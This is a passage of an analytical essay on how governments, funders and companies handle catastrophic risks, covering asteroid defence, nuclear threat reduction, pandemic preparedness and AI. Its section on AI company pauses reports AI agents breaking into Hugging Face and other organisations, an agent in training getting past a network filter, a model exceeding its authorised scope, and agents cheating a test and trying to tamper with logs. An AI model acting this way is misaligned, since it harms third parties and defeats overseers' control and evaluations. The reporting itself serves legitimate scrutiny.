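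Containing an outbreak depends on the least prepared countries, so one might expect rich countries to pay for better laboratories in poor ones out of self-interest. Vaccines are different, because a country can keep them for itself. The annex is meant to exchange data for vaccines, but the data has to come first. The vaccines follow months later, when the countries that have them will be under most pressure to keep them. Poorer countries therefore have good reason to ask for a binding contract instead of a promise. But a slow registration process could lead to more deaths everywhere, since cases can double within days.

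In September 2026, countries were still negotiating basic terms. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), written for an advocacy group that supports the poorer countries' demands, reports that they disagreed over the definition of a "pathogen with pandemic potential" and over which laboratories and databases should take part. The next round ended on 13 November without a text. *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (Boursorama, 2026) quotes the Brazilian co-chair, who saw significant progress on both halves of the bargain. Countries plan three more sessions by March 2027 and hope to adopt the annex in May, a year after the original deadline. The United States left WHO in January 2026, so the agreement may start without a country that makes many of the world's vaccines.

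### Climate treaties

Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each country chooses its own emissions target. Members must submit a new target every five years and report on their progress, but they have no legal duty to meet their targets. The United States left for the second time in January 2026. This fits the expectation that countries will do too little when the result depends on everyone's combined effort.

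The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer also depended on combined effort, and it worked. *Prisoners to me, me, me*, a Times Higher Education review of an earlier book by Barrett, gives his explanation for its success. Compliance brought large health benefits at modest cost, richer countries compensated poorer ones for switching chemicals, and members could restrict trade with countries that stayed out. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases had no comparable penalty, and he expected it to fail. A treaty can therefore change countries' incentives, at least when substitutes are cheap. Replacing fossil fuels costs far more than replacing the gases in refrigerators. Since January 2026, the European Union has used a trade measure similar to Montreal's, charging for the carbon emitted in making certain imports, such as steel and cement.

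### Declarations, panels and a dialogue on AI

Governments have also created several instruments that deal with catastrophic risk more generally or with new technology. The table shows how little they require.

| Instrument | What it contains or creates | What it binds anyone to do |
|---|---|---|
| UN Pact for the Future (2024) | 56 agreed actions, including work towards nuclear disarmament | Nothing, since it is not a treaty |
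| Declaration on Future Generations (2024), an annex to the Pact | Principles for taking later generations into account | Nothing, though the General Assembly agreed to review progress in its 2028–29 session |
| UN scientific panel on AI (2025) | 40 experts who summarise the evidence each year | The panel must report; governments and companies need not act or share data |
| UN panel on the effects of nuclear war (set up by a vote in 2024) | 21 experts who report in 2027 | The panel must report; governments need not act |
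| US-China dialogue on AI (September 2026) | Meetings on risks and benefits, and a channel for incidents | No published duty to report an incident or limit a system |

The panels could still be useful. Estimates of how far a nuclear war would cool the planet vary widely, and funders and governments need a better idea of whether to prepare for months or years without harvests. But the panels may have trouble influencing the governments that opposed them. Britain, France and Russia voted against creating the nuclear panel, and the United States voted against appointing the AI panel's members.

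Fudan University traces the AI dialogue between the US and China to a meeting between their presidents in November 2023, which led to one round of talks in Geneva in May 2024. After a summit in September 2026, the White House announced a regular dialogue, with the next meeting due by November, and a direct line for emergencies. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that neither side has explained which incidents would justify using the line or what they would tell each other. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also wanted the two countries to share ways of testing advanced models.

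Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that it covers any "major military operation". An officer who approved a machine's plan in ten seconds would arguably satisfy the requirement for human involvement.

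The incident channel seems more likely to last than any limit on AI. If an AI system from one country accidentally attacked the other's power grid, both governments would want to keep the accident from being mistaken for an act of war, so using the channel is close to a coordination problem. A limit on training would require each side to show restraint and to know what the other was running in its data centres. Four days before the United States described the military understanding, it tightened its controls on China's access to AI chips, so neither side is likely to open its data centres to the other soon.

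### A standing body for the worst risks

None of these instruments makes a single international organisation responsible for global catastrophes in general. The Global Priorities Project lists a UN Office of Existential Risk Reduction among the ways to build international support, alongside official statements, reports and training courses. In 2021 the UN Secretary-General proposed a more modest step, an "emergency platform" to bring governments, agencies and companies together after a global shock. In the Pact, governments only asked him to consider ways to strengthen the UN's response within its existing powers.

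The main objection to a general office is that progress has come from treaties on single hazards. The Montreal Protocol could restrict trade in particular chemicals, and New START's inspectors knew which missiles to count. A general office would have nothing so definite to ban or inspect. It would also combine problems with different incentives, and a quarrel over nuclear weapons could spread to talks about disease. But a treaty on a single hazard can also be weak. The Biological Weapons Convention has had no inspections in half a century.

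The best case for a general body concerns dangers that no treaty covers. If a supereruption or a nuclear war blocked sunlight and ruined harvests, countries with food would be tempted to stop exporting it. Several did so during the food price crisis of 2007–08, when the price of rice more than doubled within months. A general body could plan in advance how countries would share food, seed and fuel, and much of the plan would be the same whatever blocked the sunlight. It could also look for new dangers before governments take opposing sides on them.

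A staff of 20 might cost $5 million a year. To meet NunoSempere's strictest price for reducing risk, the office would have to reduce existential risk by about 0.01 percentage points each year, which is a lot for an office that mostly writes reports. At his loosest price, about 0.00002 points would be enough. A small office that assesses neglected risks and plans for food shortages therefore seems worth trying, as long as governments do not treat it as a substitute for inspections under the weapons treaties.

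## What evidence is there that any of this has reduced risk?

Nobody can count the extinctions this work has prevented, because humanity would probably have survived the past few decades without it. Survival so far is therefore weak evidence for or against the work having reduced risk. Suppose the risk of extinction is 0.2% a year and a programme halves it. The chance of surviving the next ten years rises from 98% to 99%, so survival would be almost as likely without the programme. Even 1,100 years of survival would be only about three times as likely with the programme as without it.

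Evaluators therefore look at intermediate results, such as asteroids found or warheads removed, and reason about what would have happened without the work. They usually have to argue that the work caused the result and that the result lowers the risk, and both claims are easiest to defend for asteroids.

### Finding asteroids

The United States Congress ordered the Spaceguard Survey to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 1 km across by 2008. The National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) estimates that about 940 exist and that astronomers had by then found nearly 85% of them. None of the objects found had a significant chance of hitting the Earth within a century. By December 2020, astronomers had found about 97%, according to the website *near earth asteroids*.

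On average, each near-Earth object has about a 1.6 in a billion chance of hitting the Earth in any year. Multiplying that by the number of objects not yet found gives the remaining risk, assuming they are as likely to hit as the known ones.

| Share found | Objects still missing | Average time between impacts by missing objects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 940 | 0.7 million years |
| 85% | 141 | 4.4 million years |
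| 97% | 28 | 22 million years |

The National Research Council estimates that expected deaths from asteroids of all sizes have fallen from more than 1,000 a year to 91. (These are averages over a very long period, in which nearly every year has no deaths and a very rare one has billions.) Some changes in these estimates come from better science rather than from the survey. *Asteroid detection*, a review by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, notes that in 2003 NASA expected the figure to be about 150 by 2008. Scientists have since lowered their estimates of tsunami damage and of the number of mid-sized asteroids.

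Each asteroid either is or is not on course to hit Earth within the next century, and a survey finds out which, as the astronomer Alan Harris explains in an article on SpaceRef. Before its results were known, the survey reduced risk, provided that somebody could deflect any asteroid it found on course to hit. The large asteroids it found will all miss, so it has given people good reason to worry less but has not yet saved anyone.

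The record is weaker for smaller asteroids, which could destroy a region but not civilisation. In *The NEO Surveyor Near Earth Asteroid Known Object Model*, Grav, Mainzer and colleagues (2023) estimate that astronomers had found 38% of those over 140 metres. Grav and colleagues expect NASA's next asteroid-hunting telescope to raise this to about 76% after five years, short of the 90% that Congress wanted by 2020. Comets from the outer solar system are even harder to guard against, because no proposed survey could list them all and we would have at most a few years' warning. As astronomers find more of the asteroids, these comets make up a larger share of the remaining danger.

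### Moving one

On 26 September 2022, NASA's Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) crashed a spacecraft of about 570 kg into Dimorphos, an asteroid roughly 150 metres across. Dimorphos orbits a larger asteroid, Didymos, and neither threatened Earth. NASA chose a pair of asteroids because ground-based telescopes could time the orbit from the dips in brightness when one passed into the other's shadow.

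If Dimorphos had only absorbed the spacecraft's momentum, its orbit of nearly 12 hours would have shortened by about 7 minutes. Rock flying backwards out of the crater would add to the push, as exhaust does for a rocket, and some simulations predicted a change of over 40 minutes. Thomas, Naidu and colleagues (2023), in *Orbital Period Change of Dimorphos Due to the DART Kinetic Impact*, used two independent methods and measured a change of 33 minutes, give or take one. *A change of the rotation period of asteroid (65803) Didymos* (2026) cites a refined figure of 33.24 minutes. Nobody doubts that the impact caused the change, which makes this the clearest experimental result in the subject.

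NASA's DART test is still a long way from a defence against extinction. The impact changed the speed of the asteroid Dimorphos by less than 3 millimetres a second. A similar change in speed ten years before a collision would shift an asteroid by very roughly 2,500 km along its path, less than half the Earth's radius. An asteroid 10 km across has about 300,000 times the mass of Dimorphos, so the same spacecraft would barely affect it.

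Engineers also need to know how other asteroids would respond to an impact. The European spacecraft Hera reached Dimorphos in November 2026. *Зонд Hera приблизлся к астероиду Диморф и показал новые детальные снимки* (2026), a Russian news report on its first findings, says that DART left a crater the size of a stadium, that one side of the asteroid is flattened, and that it now tumbles chaotically. Hundreds of previously unknown boulders, each several metres across, orbit Dimorphos and its companion asteroid. Hera still has to determine the mass of Dimorphos, which researchers need to work out how much momentum the collision transferred (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *ESA's Hera spacecraft captures images of asteroid impact crater*).

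### A real alert

A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. It was about 60 metres across, big enough to devastate a city, and monitoring centres soon found that it might hit Earth on 22 December 2032. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) describes the response. In late January the chance of an impact passed 1%, and the International Asteroid Warning Network issued its first official notice of a potential impact. The network helped observers share out time on large telescopes and avoid duplicating work. The chance peaked at about 3% before observations in the second half of February lowered it and then ruled out an impact.

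In a false alarm, the estimated chance of an asteroid impact usually rises before it falls. Suppose the first observations leave a strip of possible positions 100 times as wide as the Earth, with the Earth inside it. If every position is equally likely, the chance of a hit is about 1%. If better data narrow the strip to 32 Earth-widths and the Earth is still inside, the chance rises to about 3%. More data usually narrow the strip until it no longer includes the Earth, and the chance drops to zero.

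The procedures worked, but the timing was lucky. The asteroid became too faint for ground-based telescopes after March 2025 and will stay so until 2028. *2024 YR4* (2026), a paper on possible earlier sightings, says that 2028 would be too late to prepare a deflection mission for 2032. Astronomers still could not exclude a collision with the Moon, which had a 4% chance, until the James Webb Space Telescope observed the asteroid in February 2026. In *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026) predict that it will pass about 22,900 km from the Moon's centre. They also warn that new surveys will find many more small asteroids that fade before astronomers can determine their orbits precisely.

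The alert did not test the hardest step, which is deciding whether to pay for a mission that would probably prove unnecessary. Governments would have faced that decision if the chance had stayed at 3%, and nobody knows what they would have done.

### Soviet weapons

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine and Kazakhstan each had more than a thousand long-range nuclear warheads on their territory, and Belarus had fewer. Many storage sites were poorly guarded. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar sponsored an American programme to pay for dismantling and securing these weapons. The table shows part of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013).

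| Result | By May 2013 | Target for 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads deactivated | 7,616 | 9,265 |
| Intercontinental missiles destroyed | 926 | 1,288 |
| Missile submarines destroyed | 33 | 40 |
| Bombers eliminated | 155 | 155 |
| Declared chemical agent destroyed (tonnes) | 4,128 | 5,477 |

The programme also improved security at 24 nuclear weapons storage sites. In 1994 the United States flew about 600 kg of highly enriched uranium out of Kazakhstan. Related work by the Department of Energy helped Russia shut down its plutonium-producing reactors, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

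These are real achievements, but a "deactivated" warhead has not necessarily been destroyed. In a 2005 statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute (2005), Lugar counted 312 warheads as deactivated in 2004 and described the same 312 as removed from Russian missile systems. The owner may store a removed warhead or reuse its nuclear material.

The scorecard also cannot show what would have happened without American money. Arms treaties already required Russia to eliminate many of the missiles, and without the money it might have done so later or less safely. The strongest evidence is that Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus gave up all their nuclear weapons by the end of 1996. American money made this easier, but so did diplomacy and security assurances, and nobody can say how much each contributed.

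No terrorist has ever used a stolen Soviet warhead, which could be because the programme worked or because theft was always unlikely. The programme probably made theft and accidents less likely, and it left three fewer nuclear states. But the United States and Russia each still have about as many warheads as explode in the nuclear-winter model that the Global Priorities Project cites.

### A test of preparedness

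Covid-19 tested whether people can predict which countries will cope well with a pandemic. The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, scored countries on prevention, detection, response, health systems, compliance with international norms and general vulnerability. It ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second, and both then suffered heavily. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) found that the index did not correlate with how fast countries detected the disease or how many people died. According to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, most published studies that tested the index concluded that it had failed.

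Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that the relationship between scores and deaths changed over time in major European Union countries and the United Kingdom. Early on, countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths per person, with a correlation of 0.52 on a scale from −1 to 1. There was no correlation by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, so countries rated as better prepared tended to have fewer deaths.

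Raw death counts are misleading, partly because well-prepared countries test more people and record more of their deaths. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* corrects for under-reporting and national income, and finds that a 10% higher preparedness score was associated with an infection rate about 13.5% lower 100 days after a country's first reported case.

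Well-prepared countries also tend to have older populations. Suppose a disease kills 5% of infected people over 65 and 0.1% of everyone else. A country where a fifth of those infected are over 65 loses 1.08% of them, while one where a twentieth are over 65 loses 0.35%. The first country's death rate would be about three times as high even if both responded equally well. A 2023 study by Ledesma and colleagues in *BMJ Global Health* adjusted for both age and under-reporting, and found lower excess mortality in countries with higher scores. Some of the researchers had helped to produce the index.

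These corrections are sensible, but researchers made them after the simple test had failed, when they already knew which result would support the index. Countries with high scores also differ from others in many ways that no study can fully control for. The evidence now suggests that preparedness helps somewhat in a pandemic like Covid-19, if leaders make use of it. An engineered pandemic might be too severe for the same hospitals and laboratories to make much difference.

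### Promises and pauses at AI companies

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The change has a reasonable defence, since a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But if every company followed the new rule, none would pause in a close race, when they are most tempted to cut corners.

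Later that year OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work. The table is based on the companies' posts and on reports by Axios, the Associated Press, the Press Trust of India and Reuters.

| Company | What it stopped | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training of its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run until 28 August | Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July |
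| Anthropic, August | External cyber tests and its riskier training environments, for several weeks | Its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests |
| OpenAI, September | All other training, testing and running of its most capable models with tools, until it had extra safeguards | An agent in training had got past a network filter; the Associated Press instead links the pause to agents probing government websites |
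| OpenAI, September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |

Shelving a major product is expensive, so these decisions were more than symbolic. But a company whose agents break into other people's computers also faces lawsuits, investigations and worried customers, so the companies may have stopped simply to protect their business. Each company decided for itself what to stop and when to restart. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after it restarted its largest training run.

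The pauses are therefore evidence that companies can stop quickly after an incident, but they provide little evidence about whether a company would stop over a danger that had not yet embarrassed it, while its rivals carried on. The shelved release is the closest example, because OpenAI acted on its own results before the public had the model, but that decision followed a summer of incidents that had drawn Congress's attention.

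It is unclear whether the pauses made anyone safer. The September agent got past its filter 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, so the safeguards added over the summer were not enough. But OpenAI noticed the second escape and stopped the affected run.

### Could the work have made things worse?

Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz's foundation gave $30 million to OpenAI's non-profit in 2017, on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. As part of the arrangement, Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board, where he stayed until 2021. Forbes India reports that Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. Both companies said at the time that they were focused on safety. Critics say that such support helped start the race that safety researchers now want to slow.

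OpenAI says its non-profit received about $130 million in donations, so the grant was nearly a quarter of the total. But it was small compared with the $1 billion that Microsoft invested in 2019, and OpenAI already had rich backers, so the grant may have made little difference to the pace of AI. The effect of the board seat is just as hard to judge, because most of what a director prevents never becomes public.

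Safety work could also have sped up AI in ways that didn't involve money. NunoSempere suggests that warnings about AI's power may have attracted people who care mainly about private gain, and that successful safety-minded companies drew imitators. Safety researchers also helped develop a method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, which later made chatbots much more useful and easier to sell. Defenders of this work can reply that companies would soon have found something similar.

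Suppose that AI carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and that each extra year of preparation would cut this by half a percentage point. A grant that brought dangerous AI forward by six months would then add a quarter of a percentage point, so it would do net good only if the safety work it paid for removed more than that. Nobody has measured either effect for the OpenAI grant. NunoSempere thinks a cautious donor could favour research with little potential for harm, such as studying how models work internally. He also considers the possibility that warnings about AI can do little further damage, since everyone has now heard that it is powerful.

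### What kind of evidence each case supplies

| Case | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|
| Asteroid survey | A count of known objects, set against an estimate of how many exist |
| DART | An experiment with a measured result |
| 2024 YR4 | A real alert that tested detection and coordination |
| Nunn-Lugar | Counts of weapons, with an argument about what would have happened otherwise |
| Global Health Security Index | Correlations between countries, many of them adjusted afterwards |
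| AI pauses | Companies' announcements and press reports |
| Grant to OpenAI | Argument about what would have happened otherwise |

The evidence is best for the dangers that are easiest to observe. Asteroids follow known laws and are unaffected by what people say about them. AI companies are harder to assess because they have rivals, secrets and reasons to present themselves well. A funder who insisted on evidence as good as DART's would end up working on asteroids, which Ord considers 100,000 times less dangerous than AI.

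## Who should decide, and whose interests shape the choice?

Where there is little evidence, funders and officials have to rely on somebody's judgement about which dangers matter most. In this field, that judgement has mostly come from a small number of researchers and donors, many of whom share a moral outlook. The most thorough criticism of this arrangement comes from two insiders, Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, a revision of their 2021 paper. They support the study of human extinction but think the leading approach is too narrow and could itself be dangerous.

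### Cremer and Kemp's critique

Their first premise is that the approach rests on values few people hold. They call it "techno-utopian" and say it combines transhumanism, strong longtermism and total utilitarianism, the view that the best future is the one with the most total wellbeing, however many new people that takes. In a survey they cite, only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. The values also affect what counts as a disaster. Under Bostrom's definition, humanity would have suffered an existential catastrophe if it lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major new technology, just as if a nuclear war had killed everyone.

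The usual reply is that many of the field's conclusions don't need these values. Shulman and Thornley justify large spending on prevention by counting only the benefits to people alive now, and Cremer and Kemp accept that many moral theories give reasons to prevent extinction. So the premise is true, but it weakens only some of the field's conclusions. The contested values matter a great deal when deciding whether to build a refuge for a few thousand survivors, but hardly at all when deciding whether to screen DNA orders.

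Ord tries to postpone the dispute by having humanity make itself safe first and then reflect at length on what future it wants. Cremer and Kemp object that people cannot tell what threatens humanity's potential until they have decided what that potential is. They accept that almost nobody would choose a nuclear winter, which is enough agreement to start work on preventing nuclear war. But that agreement does not settle whether a century without new technology would be a safeguard or a loss.

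The second premise concerns definitions and methods. The probability estimates are weak, and the standard definitions do not say how large or permanent a loss must be. Researchers who study ordinary disasters look at the hazard, but also at how exposed and vulnerable people are and how they respond. Writers on existential risk more often ask whether a hazard could kill everyone, so they can overlook a moderate volcanic eruption that disables infrastructure many countries depend on. The criticism is sound, although Ord's risk factors partly address it. But Cremer and Kemp offer no ranking of their own, so a funder who agreed with them would still have to guess how dangerous AI is compared with pandemics.

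They also accuse the field of assuming that nobody can stop a dangerous technology. Their counterexample is weather modification. After the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War, a 1976 treaty banned such attacks, and research seems to have declined. The charge is weaker now than it was in 2021, because the Machine Intelligence Research Institute campaigns for a halt to AI development and the head of Anthropic has proposed pacing it.

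Cremer and Kemp's third premise is that too few people make the judgements. The main research centres are in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, billionaires pay for much of the work, and the field's scholars advise governments. Cremer and Kemp want wider participation partly because everyone bears the risk and partly because they expect diverse groups to make fewer mistakes.

The second reason, unlike the argument from fairness, depends on how accurate people's judgements are, as a simple voting model shows. If 101 people vote independently on a yes-or-no question and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, the majority is right about 2% of the time. Involving more people therefore helps only where ordinary judgement is better than chance, which is doubtful for a question like whether a safety method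 will work on a future AI system.

Defenders of the field can answer that elected governments have a poor record on these risks. Several democracies built nuclear arsenals, and the treaty against biological weapons has a support staff of about four. Defenders can also say that urgent technical work cannot wait for worldwide agreement. Cremer and Kemp propose that recommended policies go through assemblies of ordinary citizens and await wider approval. Requiring this for every decision would be far too slow, and some work, such as testing a better respirator, poses almost no risk to anyone. The requirement is much more reasonable for measures that restrict people's freedom or expose them to a new danger, such as reflecting sunlight to cool the planet.

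Their other remedies are easier to carry out. They recommend that researchers state their moral and factual assumptions, borrow methods from climate science and disaster research, recruit people with different values, and study how likely extinction is separately from how bad it would be. A funder could state its own assumptions immediately by publishing the probability estimates it uses to choose grants.

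### Surveillance as a test case

The last premise is that fear of extinction can justify dangerous measures. Cremer and Kemp describe a "stomp reflex", in which governments respond to a threat by taking emergency powers. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, and because of the threat of sudden nuclear war, its president alone can order a launch. They also cite a study which found that natural disasters killed more people where leaders had used more emergency powers, after accounting for the severity of the disaster. But leaders may take more powers because a disaster is already going badly.

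Their main example from within the field is Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default devastates the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. His hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless states become far better at policing individuals and cooperating with each other. He counts as devastation events well short of extinction, such as the death of 15% of humanity or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

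If such a weapon became easy to make, states would have to stop everyone who wanted to use it. Bostrom imagines every person wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Software would analyze the recordings and alert officers, who could send a drone or the police. He calculates that the system would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output.

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would want to cause mass destruction and could not be deterred. One in a million would be about 8,200 people. Suppose a surveillance system catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would miss 82 plotters, each perhaps able to destroy a city, and flag over eight million innocent people, about a thousand for every plotter it caught. So even very good surveillance might not prevent the attacks that are supposed to justify it.

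Bostrom's strongest argument is that governments would need years to build such a system but might have only hours or days to act after a dangerous discovery. He therefore considers building it in advance and keeping it on standby, but admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", a tyranny that someone would only have to switch on.

Readers disagree about how strongly Bostrom recommends mass surveillance. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* insists that he calls it necessary only if a certain kind of black ball exists. That reading is fairer than Cremer and Kemp's, who go too far in calling surveillance his preferred solution, because Bostrom says the hypothesis may be false and gives no overall verdict on surveillance. But he says he will discuss "almost nothing" of the potential downsides, and a government looking for an excuse could quote the paper's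 list of policy implications without its conditions. The essay *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* questions the premises, arguing that few people want a global catastrophe and that technology need not keep advancing unchecked.

Surveillance could increase existential risk overall, because Ord and Bostrom both count permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe. If universal monitoring cut the risk from engineered pandemics by two percentage points but raised the risk of permanent tyranny by three, it would make humanity less safe. Nobody knows the actual size of either effect, which is a good reason to try narrower measures first. Bostrom lists several, including background checks in some laboratories and limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored suppliers.

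So the premise still holds as a warning. Cremer and Kemp show that governments have misused other threats, but not that any has yet built a surveillance system because of research on existential risk. Bostrom's point about timing is also a reason to involve the public early, since citizens could agree on limits and expiry dates for emergency powers before anyone needs them.

Individuals can also decide that an emergency justifies violence. In April 2026 police arrested a 20-year-old accused of throwing a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the suspect had written about existential risk from AI and posted in an online forum run by the protest group PauseAI, which condemned the attack.

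### Money and independence

Funders who own shares in AI companies can lose money when those companies' risks become public. Cari Tuna told Forbes India that she and Dustin Moskovitz moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit partly to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". The couple no longer profit personally from the stake, but the money available for grants still depends on Anthropic's success. Neither they nor their foundation own shares in OpenAI.

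Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, which Tuna chairs. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in under contract to METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, alongside two METR staff. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Coefficient, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, according to Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026).

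An interest in Anthropic could make a funder welcome bad news about OpenAI, its rival, or fear bad news about AI companies in general. There is no evidence that either attitude affected the investigation. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* quotes the investigators' statement that they took no payment from OpenAI. Their findings were specific enough that OpenAI could dispute them. For example, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents found a way to cheat on their test within four hours, then spent days trying to fool the scoring system, including by trying to tamper with logs.

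Access may be a bigger problem than grants. The three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), and so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* wanted outsiders to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates plane crashes.

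In September 2026 Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". The programme OpenAI announced in November gives METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire narrower access. Apollo will work inside the company for four months, but OpenAI can withhold information for reasons such as security and choose which staff the assessors may speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an outside researcher says that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Its announcement,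 *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also includes rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

A company can pay for research without choosing who does it. In February 2026 OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, an AI safety research fund run by Britain's AI Security Institute. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that the institute will select projects through its existing process. OpenAI's money is about a fifth of the fund, so the institute could probably do without it. A group that relies on one main donor has less freedom, even if the donor never interferes.

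### Is the field running a campaign?

David Sacks, who argued in 2025 that public distrust of AI was manufactured, says groups tied to effective altruism belong to a "Doomer Industrial Complex". A White House memo accused the movement of preferring "shrimp over families". The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, makes the most detailed version of the charge in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, which alleges a "premeditated effort" to win support for a government-ordered slowdown. It traces financial and employment links behind a July 2026 open letter signed by 1,300 employees of AI companies, and says activists exploited the Hugging Face attack and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone.

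Many of the links seem real. The Dossier, a partisan newsletter, reported in April that staff of the Center for AI Safety had founded Humans First, a group aimed at conservatives, and that the centre had received over $12 million from Coefficient. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* reported that another protest group, Irreplaceable, was offering organisers $2,000 a week without naming its donors. One of Irreplaceable's strategists also works for the Center for AI Safety.

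These links show that paid advocates coordinate, as they do in most political campaigns, but not that the danger is invented. OpenAI's own agents carried out the attack that alarmed people most. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It's Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* argues that no fake grassroots campaign could have got Coxon's message over 100 million views in a day. So many views are evidence of real interest, though they don't rule out paid promotion.

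The AI industry also pays for influence. According to Obsolete, Build American AI, a group tied to an industry-funded political committee, offered online personalities deals such as $5,000 per video through a marketing agency to present Chinese AI as a threat. This weakens the industry's complaint, but a protest group that wants people to trust it should still name its donors.

New money could make the hostility worse. In *The Flood*, Leicht expects newly rich AI employees to spend heavily on politics and fears that most of the money will go to a few high-profile organisations. He gives the example of a draft federal law that would have strengthened safety rules for the most capable models but overridden many state laws. A leading safety group opposed it and ran advertisements against one of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan. Other politicians may conclude that proposing a compromise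 is dangerous. Leicht wants donors to fund a wider range of groups, including some that would accept such compromises and some that can talk to each party. He admits that he liked the draft. Its opponents were betting that public concern would grow and bring them a better law, and the autumn's events made that more plausible.

### What the public wants

Opinion polls give different impressions depending on what they ask.

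| Poll | Sample | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | 20,810 American adults | How concerned are you that AI might end the human race? | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| Rethink Priorities, June 2023 | About 2,400 American adults | Which of five dangers is most likely to cause human extinction? | 42% nuclear war, 4% AI |
| David Shor, autumn 2026 | American voters; no size given | How likely is it that AI could threaten humanity's survival? | 64% very or somewhat likely |

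*The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Shor's results without the exact wording. People who think something "somewhat likely" to be a possible threat may still consider it remote. Shor also found that AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues in importance to voters, about level with crime, even after its importance had risen as much in a week as in the whole previous year. Many people seem to fear AI without putting it ahead of their other concerns.

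The best-known study of how people value the future, published in 2019 by Stefan Schubert and colleagues, put a version of Parfit's question to 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. It asked them to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity and one that kills everyone. Without further prompting, fewer than a quarter of the British sample thought the difference between the second and third outcomes was greater than the difference between the first and second. When the researchers said that survivors would go on to build a wonderful future, about three-quarters thought so. Neither side can therefore claim public support based on one version of the question.

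Citizens' assemblies let people learn about a subject before they answer. Cremer and Kemp note that assemblies on climate change have recommended sweeping measures and that people's concern often grows as they deliberate. The 150 people chosen by lot for France's climate convention of 2019–20 proposed making severe environmental destruction, or ecocide, a crime. Parliament later adopted a weaker offence. But the government had asked them how to cut emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, not whether climate change deserved more attention than pandemics or nuclear war. To learn the public's priorities, an assembly would need a fixed budget to divide among those dangers and everyday needs such as hospitals.
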